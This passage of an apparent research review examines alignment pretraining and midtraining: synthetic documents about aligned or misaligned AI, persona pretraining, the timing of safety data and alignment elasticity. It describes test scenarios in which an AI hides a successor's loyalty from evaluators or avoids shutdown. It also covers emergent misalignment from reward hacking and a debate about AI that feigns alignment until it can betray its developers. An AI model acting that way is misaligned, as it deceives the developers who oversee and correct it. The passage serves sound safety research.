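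The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. One received the ordinary data. Another received the same data after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, including science fiction about AI villains. The blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, and the team repeated other documents to fill the gap. The other two models received the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems choosing a misaligned action, and the other's described them choosing an aligned one.

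The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own values while hiding this from evaluators. The misaligned option always has some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

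The team based its synthetic documents on 2,671 of these questions. For each question, other language models wrote about 2,800 aligned documents and about 2,800 misaligned ones, in forms such as news articles, lectures, research papers and film plots. The aligned documents often describe an AI system considering the misaligned action and deciding against it. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect generalises. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after post-training. The post-trained models had a system prompt describing them as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

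| Pretraining data | Base model, questions with matching documents | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, questions with matching documents | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misalignment text added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Alignment text added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding alignment text had a much larger effect on the base model than filtering, and it worked equally well on the held-out questions. It would also be easier for developers to add 1 per cent of new documents than to find and remove everything negative about AI. The evidence that negative text does harm is weaker. Adding more of it raised the misaligned rate by only six points, and did not raise it at all on held-out questions. Filtering had a larger effect than adding negative text, but the blocklist removed favourable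 and neutral discussion of AI as well as negative discussion.

A model that guessed between the two options would choose the misaligned one half the time, so the unfiltered base model's 45 per cent could reflect indecision as much as a tendency towards misalignment. That model also had the strongest tendency of the four to choose an option by its position, though the team averaged over both orders to cancel this out. The fall to 9 per cent is still a real change, but some of it may come from the model learning which answer people expect of a good AI system.

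The documents also closely resemble the test. The held-out questions had no documents of their own, but they cover the same kinds of risk, in the same format, as the questions the documents were based on. Tice and colleagues also tried two sets of stories that were less like the test. One had 5,219 stories featuring a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and the other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character identified by a special token. Both did considerably worse than the question-based documents. The team suggests that stories use many of their tokens on plot and scenery, and that a model of this size may not be able to apply lessons from low-stakes fiction to high-stakes decisions. It also accepts that similarity to the test may be the main reason the question-based documents worked better.

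### What remains after post-training

Developers don't release base models as assistants, so the effects that remain after post-training matter more. Tice and colleagues put all four models through supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on more than 250,000 pairs. They followed the Olmo 3 recipe but left out reinforcement learning. The model trained with alignment text still chose the misaligned action in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. Without a system prompt, the rates were 13 and 35 per cent.

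The model trained on misalignment text was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it unexpectedly did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour early on represents it more clearly, so post-training can suppress it more easily. This would fit SafeLM's poor result with only the safest pages. However, the model had already become less misaligned early in midtraining, while it was still receiving misalignment text, and the team has no clear explanation for that. Adding such text only near the end of base training left the post-trained model worse than the unfiltered one, so these results are not a recommendation to train on it.

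Post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate from 45 to 34 per cent, and the choice of safety data may be one reason it didn't fall further. The fine-tuning examples mostly teach a model to refuse toxic or dangerous requests from users, whereas the test measures an AI system's own conduct, such as deceiving its developers or seeking power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch complicates comparisons between alignment pretraining and ordinary post-training, but argue that it doesn't affect their main finding, because all four models had the same post-training.

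The paper's results for other models show why the mismatch matters. With the same system prompt, Ai2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 chose the misaligned action 8 per cent of the time on the questions with matching documents, and Olmo 3 did so 13 per cent of the time. Neither was trained on the paper's alignment documents, so a developer can reach a similar score by other means, and the unfiltered model is a fairly weak baseline. The comparison doesn't identify a cause, because the Olmo models had much more pretraining than the experimental ones and differ from them in many other ways.

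Adding alignment text lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 49 to 45 per cent. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but scores on an easy science test and a test of physical common sense each fell by 11 points. The drop might be partly noise, because a model trained on filtered data plus alignment text kept its scores on both tests and averaged 47 per cent across all seven. Training one model took about 20,000 processor hours and cost roughly $35,000, so the team could not afford to repeat runs to measure how much scores vary between them.

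### Why descriptions might change behaviour

The proposed explanation begins with out-of-context learning, in which a model learns a fact from statements in its training text and later acts on it in a different setting. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a simple example. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

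Documents about AI could work in the same way, with "AI assistant" taking the place of Pangolin. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the spread of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when it has to act as a particular character. One way to write this is as a sum over the characters, c, that the assistant might turn out to be:

p(misaligned action | assistant) = Σ_c p(misaligned action | c) · p(c | assistant)

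Suppose the model can draw on only two characters, a film villain that chooses the misaligned action 85 per cent of the time and a trustworthy system that does so 5 per cent of the time. If the model gives both equal weight, it will choose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. To reduce this to 9 per cent, the villain's weight has to fall from 50 to 5 per cent. These numbers are invented to match the experiment, but they illustrate how new documents could change the model's behaviour without removing its knowledge of villains.

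Marks and colleagues at Anthropic extend this idea to post-training. According to their persona selection model, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story.

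Some evidence for the persona account comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may say that it wants to harm humans. On this account, insecure code is evidence about the sort of character who would write it, and training makes the Assistant more like that character. If the prompts in the training data ask for insecure code, the same code only shows that the Assistant follows instructions, and the wider misalignment largely disappears. Researchers have also found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also becomes active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

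Marks and colleagues recommend adding descriptions of admirable AI systems to the training data. They think this matters most for traits that few fictional characters have, such as being comfortable with being switched off or working with many copies of oneself. They cite Tice and colleagues as showing that descriptions of malign AI make the post-trained assistant more malign. This is true of the models given such text late in training, but the model given it throughout pretraining ended up better than the unfiltered model. The persona account doesn't obviously predict this result, or the weak effect of stories about good AI.

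Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The Assistant may be the only source of goals in the system. If so, giving it a good character would largely solve the problem. But the underlying network could have goals of its own and play the Assistant only as a means to them. Text about good AI characters might then improve the Assistant's behaviour without changing the network's goals.

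Readers raised a related objection in an online discussion of Tice and colleagues' paper. A story about an AI system that behaves well could be about a trustworthy system or about one that is waiting for a chance to betray its developers. In terms of probability,

new odds = old odds × p(text | trustworthy) / p(text | pretending)

and if both kinds of system would behave identically in every document, the last factor is 1 and the documents change nothing. A supporter of the method replied that the two do differ over time. Documents could describe systems that have been in use for years, with many opportunities to seize power, and have never taken one. The critic answered that a clever enough pretender would act only when it was sure nobody was testing it, and that developers can't write training text for every such situation. Another participant took a more practical view, arguing that what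 matters is which systems training actually produces, and that different data can change this. The experiments can't settle the disagreement, since models of this size are not capable of sophisticated long-term deception.

Tice and colleagues accept that their questions are simple. They say that more realistic tests would need long contexts and tool use, which their models can't manage, and that they chose to spend their budget comparing several small models instead of training one more capable model. They describe the test as measuring propensities, not whether a model would carry out a misaligned plan. This is a serious limitation, because a model can behave differently when it takes actions than when it answers questions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which ordinary alignment training made a misaligned model safe on chat-like prompts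 but left it misaligned in agentic tasks.

It is also unclear how reliably a belief learned from documents carries over into behaviour. In the same Anthropic experiment, reward hacking, or exploiting the way a task is scored without doing what the developer wanted, led to emergent misalignment. Pretraining-style documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character eliminated this effect. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), by contrast, synthetic documents taught a model that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned, but learning to hack still made it broadly misaligned. This happened even though the model defended its view in debates and under adversarial prompting. Prompts that presented hacking as acceptable during training worked much better. Tice and colleagues' alignment documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

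### Giving the assistant a voice in pretraining

Tice and colleagues' documents describe what an AI system does in the third person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* instead adds first-person comments to the pretraining text, as if the future assistant were reading it and reacting. To produce them, a language model reads a document up to a random point and writes a short comment on it. The comments are meant to express the values in a written constitution, and they often cite one of its articles. Each comment is inserted where the model stopped reading, after a special marker that later also introduces the assistant's turns in conversation.

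The reflections average 53 tokens and make up 0.55 per cent of the training text. They appear in about a tenth of the documents. SafeLM's classifier rated half of these documents, measured by tokens, as harmful, and the other half are a random sample of benign ones. The classifier's many false alarms matter less for this method than for Safety Reflection Pretraining, because this method needs reflections on harmless text anyway.

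The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. It compared adding reflections throughout pretraining with adding them only in the last phase, training on ordinary data, and training on filtered data. It then fine-tuned every model on the same 300,000 supervised conversations, which it had rewritten to match the voice of the reflections.

One test uses moral dilemmas that the training never targeted. Each has two options, such as reporting fabricated results in a drug trial or hiding them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The model with reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, and about 19 points less often than the one with late reflections. It also ranked truthfulness and justice as its highest values, whereas the ordinary model favoured learning and creativity. In an earlier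 experiment with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, these advantages in the dilemmas were only about 2 and 4 points. The team concludes that small experiments may underestimate such methods, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, particularly as the number of parameters and the amount of data changed together.

Reflections also made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Adding reflections late worked at least as well against jailbreaks as adding them throughout. The assistant's refusals therefore seem to depend on different parts of training than its choices in dilemmas do.

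The results of the dilemmas also depend heavily on post-training. When the team fine-tuned the models on the original answers to the same prompts instead of the rewritten ones, the advantage in the dilemmas did not appear. The team says post-training has to attach the assistant to the character from pretraining, and calls this "persona binding". Another experiment shows that some of what the model learns in pretraining does carry over to the finished assistant. The team removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution and checked whether the assistant still cited it. The ordinary model never did. The model with reflections throughout pretraining cited the missing articles 21 per cent as often as it did after fine-tuning on the full set of examples.

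The connection is easy to damage. After further training on chemistry texts, the models with early reflections still did better than the others on the dilemmas, but all models became less aligned. On one set of direct harmful requests, the success rate of attacks rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing in one safety example from the original fine-tuning for every 20 chemistry examples prevented most of this. Replacing the special marker at the start of the assistant's turn with an ordinary label also damaged every model's refusals, especially those of the models with reflections.

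In the smaller experiment, third-person reflections and plain summaries did about as well as ordinary data on questions about the constitution, which suggests that the first-person voice matters. Tice and colleagues did get large effects from third-person descriptions, but the two teams used different tests and very different documents, so their results don't directly conflict.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* concludes from these results that post-training controls which character the assistant becomes but can't install values that pretraining didn't teach. This goes further than the experiments support, because post-training consisted only of supervised fine-tuning on single exchanges. It included no preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, and the team lists the latter as an open problem. The dilemmas also share the main weakness of Tice and colleagues' questions. The team compared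 the probabilities the model gave to two prepared options, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when answering freely.

### The same objective with different text

Synthetic pretraining data is harder to recognise as an alignment method than tagging or filtering. Conditional pretraining adds tags that someone later supplies at generation, and a developer can express filtering as a weight of 0 in the loss. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, changed neither the architecture nor the training algorithm. Their model trains on alignment documents by next-token prediction, with the same weight as every other page. The same is true of SafeLM's rewritten pages and refusals, though SafeLM also uses tags, which have their own decoding method.

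Sorting methods by algorithm therefore can't distinguish this work from ordinary pretraining. It puts an invented news story about an AI system that accepts being shut down in the same class as the synthetic mathematics problems in Olmo 3's midtraining data. The algorithm also doesn't show when the training took place, because *Shallow Beliefs* used similar synthetic documents in fine-tuning, after someone else had finished the base model. Separating these cases requires knowing what the text is meant to teach and at what stage the model learns from it.

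## Midtraining and the timing of safety data

Giving pretraining its own class requires deciding where pretraining ends, and midtraining is the main difficulty. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term "midtraining" to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024 and notes that it has no widely agreed definition.

Two related practices make the boundary even less clear. In continued pretraining, developers take a base model, often one that another organisation has released, and train it on more documents. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers describe a fact or value, have a language model write many documents that take it for granted, and train an existing model on them. They often use this to build "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw for others to study. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) notes that other teams mix synthetic documents into pretraining or midtraining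 to instil aligned values.

### Four tests for where pretraining ends

By the simplest test, everything before post-training counts as pretraining. This includes midtraining, as well as continued pretraining if the model is not yet an assistant. Synthetic document fine-tuning may or may not count, because researchers can start from either a base model or a finished assistant.

Some cases are hard to place even then. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a base model on synthetic documents, measured how much each weight had changed, and added the changes to an assistant made from the same base:

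new assistant = old assistant + (base model after the documents − base model before them)

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* also transfers what a model learned in continued pretraining to a post-trained model. In both cases, a base model did the learning, but the result was transferred to the assistant after its post-training.

A test based on the training objective is whether the model learns by next-token prediction. All three practices pass, but so does supervised fine-tuning, which puts the boundary in the middle of post-training. A stricter version could require the model to learn from every token, since supervised fine-tuning usually trains it only on the response. But the midtraining of one model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* would fail that version, because the model was given the annotated documents again as context and learned to predict only the reflections inserted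 in them.

Another criterion is the form of the data. Baines and colleagues define alignment midtraining partly by this criterion, as training on documents without user and assistant turns, generally before supervised fine-tuning. Synthetic document fine-tuning meets the criterion even when it starts from a finished assistant. Ordinary midtraining meets it only in part. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, a survey by Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), lists chatbot conversations in the midtraining data of one model and instruction data in that of several others. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining to familiarize their models with the format of the tests.

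The last test is the share of computation. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe midtraining as intermediate in data and computation. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives the typical order of the dataset sizes as

pretraining > midtraining > post-training

This order doesn't always hold. In one experiment, Tice and colleagues used 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining, followed by about 4 billion of supervised fine-tuning. In Olmo 3, midtraining and the extension to longer texts used about 5 per cent as many tokens as pretraining, whereas the extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think alone took about 12 per cent as much processor time. Synthetic document fine-tuning can be much smaller. *Propensities Please* (2026) typically uses 2 million tokens in about 1,000 documents, and reports that after about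 1 million tokens, models already recalled the new facts well.

| Test for belonging to pretraining | Midtraining | Continued pretraining of a released base model | Fine-tuning on synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes place before post-training | Yes | Yes | Only if it starts from a base model |
| Uses next-token prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses documents instead of conversations | Mostly | Usually | Yes |
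| Uses more computation than post-training | Depends on the amount of reinforcement learning | Depends on the run | Rarely |

Researchers' terms don't follow any one of these tests. *Alignment midtraining for animals* calls its continued pretraining both a form of midtraining and "mechanically equivalent" to synthetic document fine-tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* uses "midtraining" and "finetune" for the same step.

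Position in training is the best boundary for a classification by phase, because a phase is a period in a model's development. The form of the data is still worth recording separately, because a document describing a trustworthy AI system may teach a model something similar before and after post-training. A classification based only on position would hide that similarity.

### Whether midtraining is a stage of its own

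In their survey, Mo and colleagues argue that midtraining is a "distinct and coherent stage" in which developers switch to better data, make smaller adjustments to the weights, and increase the length of text the model can handle. They treat these changes as mutually reinforcing. For example, better data makes each remaining token more useful, while smaller adjustments let the model absorb that data without becoming unstable.

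But the survey also calls midtraining a stage "in LLM pretraining", and describes it as the second of Olmo 2's two pretraining stages. *ReMiT* (2026) has the same ambiguity. It presents midtraining as an intermediate stage between pretraining and post-training, but draws it as part of the "pre-training pipeline".

The survey's own examples make midtraining look less coherent as a stage, because they mainly share their position between pretraining and post-training. MiniCPM was trained on 20 billion tokens of better data with a decaying learning rate, but had no separate long-context extension. DeepSeek-V3 had 120 billion tokens of long-context extension, but no separate stage of training on better data with a decaying learning rate.

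Mo and colleagues focus mostly on capabilities, where the reason to treat midtraining as a separate stage is that developers change the data and the training settings together. For alignment, it matters more whether the same text has a different effect when it appears late in training.

### Adding alignment text at the end

Tice and colleagues tested this with their documents about well-behaved AI systems. Their main model was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread over pretraining and midtraining. Another was trained on about 500 million tokens of them, only during midtraining, which is the last 9 per cent of base-model training. For a third, they trained the finished baseline on 1 billion more tokens, half from alignment documents and half repeated from midtraining. They call this extra run the final 1 per cent of training, though 1 billion out of 551 billion tokens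 is closer to 0.2 per cent.

Before post-training, the late additions changed behaviour the most. After post-training, the model with alignment text throughout was slightly ahead, choosing the misaligned action in 13.2 per cent of cases, compared with 15.2 per cent for the model that received it only in the extra run. The unfiltered model's rate was about 35 per cent, so the short run achieved roughly nine tenths of the improvement:

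(35 − 15.2) / (35 − 13.2) ≈ 0.91

Tice and colleagues conclude that adding alignment text only in midtraining captures most of the benefit. This conclusion is strengthened by the fact that the midtraining-only models came close to the results of the model with alignment text throughout, using less than a tenth as many alignment tokens. They also kept slightly more general ability, averaging 47 per cent on the seven capability tests, against 45 for the other model. The losses differed by test. On an easy science test the midtraining-only models scored 83 per cent and the other model 74, but on a broad test of knowledge they scored 47 and it scored 51.

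### Starting safety data at different points

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the starting point over a much longer stretch of training. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and used SafeLM's rewritten pages, refusals and tags. One model received this material from the beginning. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20 or 60 per cent of the run before receiving it, and a final model trained on safe text throughout. The team also repeated the comparison without the tags.

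Their abstract states that earlier interventions generally produce more robust models, but the detailed results are less uniform. With ordinary decoding, starting after 20 or 60 per cent gave the safest base models and the safest instruction-tuned ones. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting after about 20 per cent worked best. With SafeLM's decoding method, which relies on the tags, starting from the beginning was best.

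Another attack searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. With the special decoding method, the models that started after 20 or 60 per cent resisted this attack much better than the one that started at the beginning. The starting point made no noticeable difference with ordinary decoding.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before safety text can teach it more than superficial rules. The tags, they suggest, might work better when introduced early because the model has longer to learn which text they go with. To examine this, the team trained a simple classifier to tell safe from harmful text using each model's internal activity, and it was most accurate for models that had seen the tags from the beginning. This fits the explanation for tags, but the team presents both ideas as hypotheses.

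The models that started seeing safety material earlier also saw more of it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that more material did not consistently make a model safer. Quantity is therefore unlikely to explain all the results, but an early start could still have improved some results by adding material and worsened others because the timing was bad.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* controls for quantity by comparing models with early and late reflections that learned from exactly the same tokens, although the late model processed the annotated documents a second time. The early start still helped on moral dilemmas, but not against jailbreaks. On the harder questions about the constitution, the early model's advantage grew from about 7 points in the smaller experiment to 14 in the larger one. The early model stayed ahead on the constitution and the dilemmas when the team varied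 the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0 to 60 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual choice of post-training data.

### Effects that appear only after more training

A test immediately after post-training may miss some of the benefit of introducing data early. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models whose initial training on general web text did or did not include music texts. All the models were then trained on music texts, followed by instructions. They performed similarly after the music stage, but after the instruction stage, the models with early exposure often retained much more of what they had learned from the music texts.

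The finding concerns music rather than safety, but it is relevant to Tice and colleagues' comparison. They measured the gap of two percentage points between their early and late models straight after post-training, and it might change if a customer then fine-tuned both. Sam and colleagues saw the clearest benefits of safety data after fine-tuning on mathematics. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, early reflections gave a lead on dilemmas that also lasted through further training on chemistry texts.

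OpenAI tested whether the effects of alignment text added late in training last through a more demanding kind of post-training. Its researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, after standard pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of documents about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, without any safety training.

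On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures might make the subject more prominent to a model, whichever action the AI in the document takes. It also suggests that inserting the documents earlier might have a longer-lasting effect, but its experiment did not include a model trained that way.

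### Teaching reasons during midtraining

The content of the documents may matter as much as their timing. In a 2026 study of "Model Spec midtraining", Chloe Li, Nevan Wichers and others trained models on documents about a specification of how an assistant should behave and the reasons for it. According to Baines and colleagues, the study found that such documents influence what a model learns from later fine-tuning examples that leave its motives open. They also cite work at Anthropic in which documents about a constitution improved behaviour in new agentic tests, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's documents were fictional scenarios, so the different results may come from the documents, the models or the post-training.

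Baines and colleagues reproduced the basic effect and then looked for conditions under which it fails. In their invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work among qualified crews and never mentions price. Another describes dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew lead to the same choice.

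When the principles conflicted, this model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the cheaper crew reduced that to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and supported it about as often as before, so a tester who only asked about its principles would have missed the change.

Midtraining also taught rules less reliably when no fine-tuning example demonstrated them. For two such clauses of the charter, it raised correct behaviour from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when the team replaced worked examples of those clauses in the documents with general descriptions. This casts doubt on whether explaining a principle will be enough in situations that nobody can demonstrate.

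These experiments show that later data can easily override midtraining, but they don't show that earlier training would have held up better, since every model received its documents at the same stage. They also mostly use one simplified setting and one run per condition. Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have more effective methods than the public ones used in these experiments.

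### Early and late mean different things

Much of the apparent disagreement between Tice and colleagues and Sam and colleagues comes from what they count as late. The latest start Sam and colleagues tested leaves 240 billion tokens of training, or 40 per cent of the run. Their remaining model never received the safety material, so it can't show the effect of adding it in the last tenth. Their results are compatible with late insertion working well, and some favour waiting.

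The results of Tice and colleagues and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* are harder to reconcile. Both test how an AI system would act when it has a reason to misbehave, yet Tice and colleagues found that adding text late in training was nearly sufficient, while *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that it gave no improvement. One likely reason is that the texts differ in how closely they match the tests. Tice and colleagues wrote their documents from the test questions, whereas the reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* never targeted the test dilemmas. A model may be able to learn the right answer to a familiar kind of question late in training, but need longer exposure to apply the same values elsewhere. Testing this would require adding the same documents, in equal amounts, either early or late in training, then comparing the models' behavior in familiar and unfamiliar situations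 after reinforcement learning.

Whether safety data can be added late in pretraining would affect how much computation research needs, as well as how methods are classified. If computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, Tice and colleagues' extra run of 1 billion tokens took about 36 processor hours, against 20,000 for training a model from scratch. When late insertion is enough, researchers can try many versions on a released base model, and the boundary with post-training matters less because the same documents might also work a little later. When early exposure is necessary, each version needs a new pretraining run, and pretraining is a distinct phase for alignment because later training can't fully replace what the model learned there. The evidence so far suggests that late insertion is enough for resistance to jailbreaks and that early exposure is necessary for unfamiliar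 moral choices, but the evidence for early exposure comes largely from one experiment with 3-billion-parameter models.

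## What the two-way classification loses, and what can be said for it

Leaving pretraining out of a classification does harm only if it leads someone to a wrong conclusion. A reader might conclude that the base model is fixed, that later training erases whatever pretraining taught, that anyone who can use one training-time method can use them all, or that each method acts in a single phase. Some of these mistakes matter more than others, and the two-way classification still works well for many readers.

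### The base model as a fixed starting point

The standard theory of preference optimisation takes the starting model as given. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward for a response y to a prompt x. As in DPO, π₀ is the frozen reference model and β controls how strongly π is kept close to it. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge.

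Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine into one:

−β · E[ log π(y|x) / ( π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between π and the expression in the lower half of the fraction, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. A divergence can't be negative, so the best policy makes it zero:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

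where Z(x) does the rescaling. Dividing this formula for one answer by the same formula for another gives the comparison that Berdoz and colleagues use.

The reward multiplies whatever probability the reference model supplied. Suppose β is 0.1 and a misaligned choice earns 0.14 less reward than the aligned one, which cuts its odds to about a quarter. The result depends on the starting rate:

45%: odds 0.82 → 0.20, or about 17%

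9%: odds 0.099 → 0.025, or about 2.4%

These starting rates come from two of the base models that Tice and colleagues trained, one on ordinary data and one with added documents about well-behaved AI. In this idealised case, the first model's odds of a misaligned choice are about eight times the second's both before and after post-training, so the benefit of the better pretraining data carries over in full.

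The measured results look very different. All of the team's models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so if the formula described the whole process with one fixed reward, post-training would multiply the odds by the same factor for every model. The table shows rates without a system prompt, on questions that had matching documents. "Final run" means the extra 1 billion tokens at the end of base-model training.

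| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 0.66 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 1.0 |
| Misalignment text throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 0.36 |
| Misalignment text in the final run | 73.5% | 45.7% | 0.30 |
| Alignment text throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 1.5 |
| Alignment text in the final run | 0.9% | 15.2% | About 20 |

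Post-training improved the worst models and made the best ones worse. Supervised fine-tuning probably explains much of this, because its loss has no reference model to keep the model near its starting point. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the demonstrations, wherever it began. With unlimited training on examples of every situation, two models with different pretraining would end up behaving the same. DPO does have a reference model, but it is the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, so DPO can preserve only what remains after that stage.

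The formula also assumes a reward for the choices in the test, but the safety data in this post-training mostly concerned harmful requests from users, so the changes in the table are largely side effects. The prompts differed too, since only the base models were told that they were an AI. That difference can't explain the pattern, because when the system prompt was "You are an AI assistant", the post-trained model with ordinary data had a rate of 41 per cent and the one with alignment text throughout had a rate of 12 per cent.

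Treating the base model as fixed still hides how much pretraining can affect the finished model. Post-training lowered the ordinary model's rate by about 10 points, while adding alignment text to pretraining lowered the finished model's rate by about 22. A post-training recipe aimed at these risks might have narrowed that difference. But the formula doesn't predict the size of the difference well, so anyone who wants to know how much a change in pretraining will matter has to test the finished model.

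### Does later training override pretraining?

The opposite worry is that fine-tuning changes too little. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to move a fine-tuned model back towards what it learned in pretraining.

Their theory treats a model as a compression program, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. It considers a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and a much smaller third dataset that disturbs the model. Up to a constant factor, the damage to the model's fit is inversely proportional to the size of each dataset:

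damage to alignment fit / damage to pretraining fit ≈ size of pretraining data / size of alignment data

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the supervised fine-tuning data counts as the alignment data, the ratio for Olmo 3's larger model is at least 76. If the theorem applied directly, further training would damage what the model learned in fine-tuning far more than what it learned in pretraining.

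However, the theorem describes a model that learns from all three datasets as one mixture, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also assumes that the patterns in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few patterns account for most of the text. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theory's main limitation.

Their first experiment tests whether moving a model away from its pretraining is harder than moving it back. They split a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each part. Then they trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and vice versa. They used three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and three datasets, covering general instructions, truthfulness and safety. Training later copies on answers from earlier ones gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons.

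The consistency is impressive, but the gaps ranged from 0.09 (0.32 against 0.23) down to 0.0002 (0.1721 against 0.1719). The two directions also used different answers as training text, and loss depends partly on how predictable the text is, so some of the difference could come from the earlier copies writing more predictable answers.

The second experiment is more direct. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. In one task the good behaviour was continuing film reviews positively, and in the other it was answering safely. Models trained on more good examples scored higher at first than those trained on fewer, but lower after training on the bad ones. Scores fell quickly and then levelled off, which they interpret as a return to the pretraining distribution. The shape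 of the curve alone can't settle this, because scores would also level off if the model had finished learning the bad behaviour.

The initial drop was faster in larger versions of Qwen, tested from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data, tested from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. These ranges are narrow, and the team lacked the resources to test elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

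A small amount of data that demonstrates the behaviour being tested can outweigh thousands of times as much text that describes it. In an invented world of trading crews, Baines and colleagues used 190 million tokens of midtraining to teach a model to follow a charter, and 164 conflicting examples were enough to reverse its choices. Those examples contain 45,000 or 80,000 tokens, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right. The same number of examples in the other direction cut a profit-seeking model's choice of the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 per cent. The web contains nothing about this charter, so the effect of the examples can't just be a return to the profit-seeking a model knew from the web.

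Elasticity would make the content of pretraining more important, because that is what a model returns to. Consistent with this, Tice and colleagues report that the effects of their alignment text survived further fine-tuning on harmless tasks. Ji and colleagues did not vary what the pretraining text said, so their experiments don't test the idea. They accept that cleaning pretraining data can make a model's final behaviour easier to change, but say it is not cost-effective and favour developing better alignment algorithms. They give no figures for the cost. The classifier in the *Deep Ignorance* filter used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model, so the objection is weaker for an organisation that is going to pretrain anyway.

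### Who can act, and how easily others can undo it

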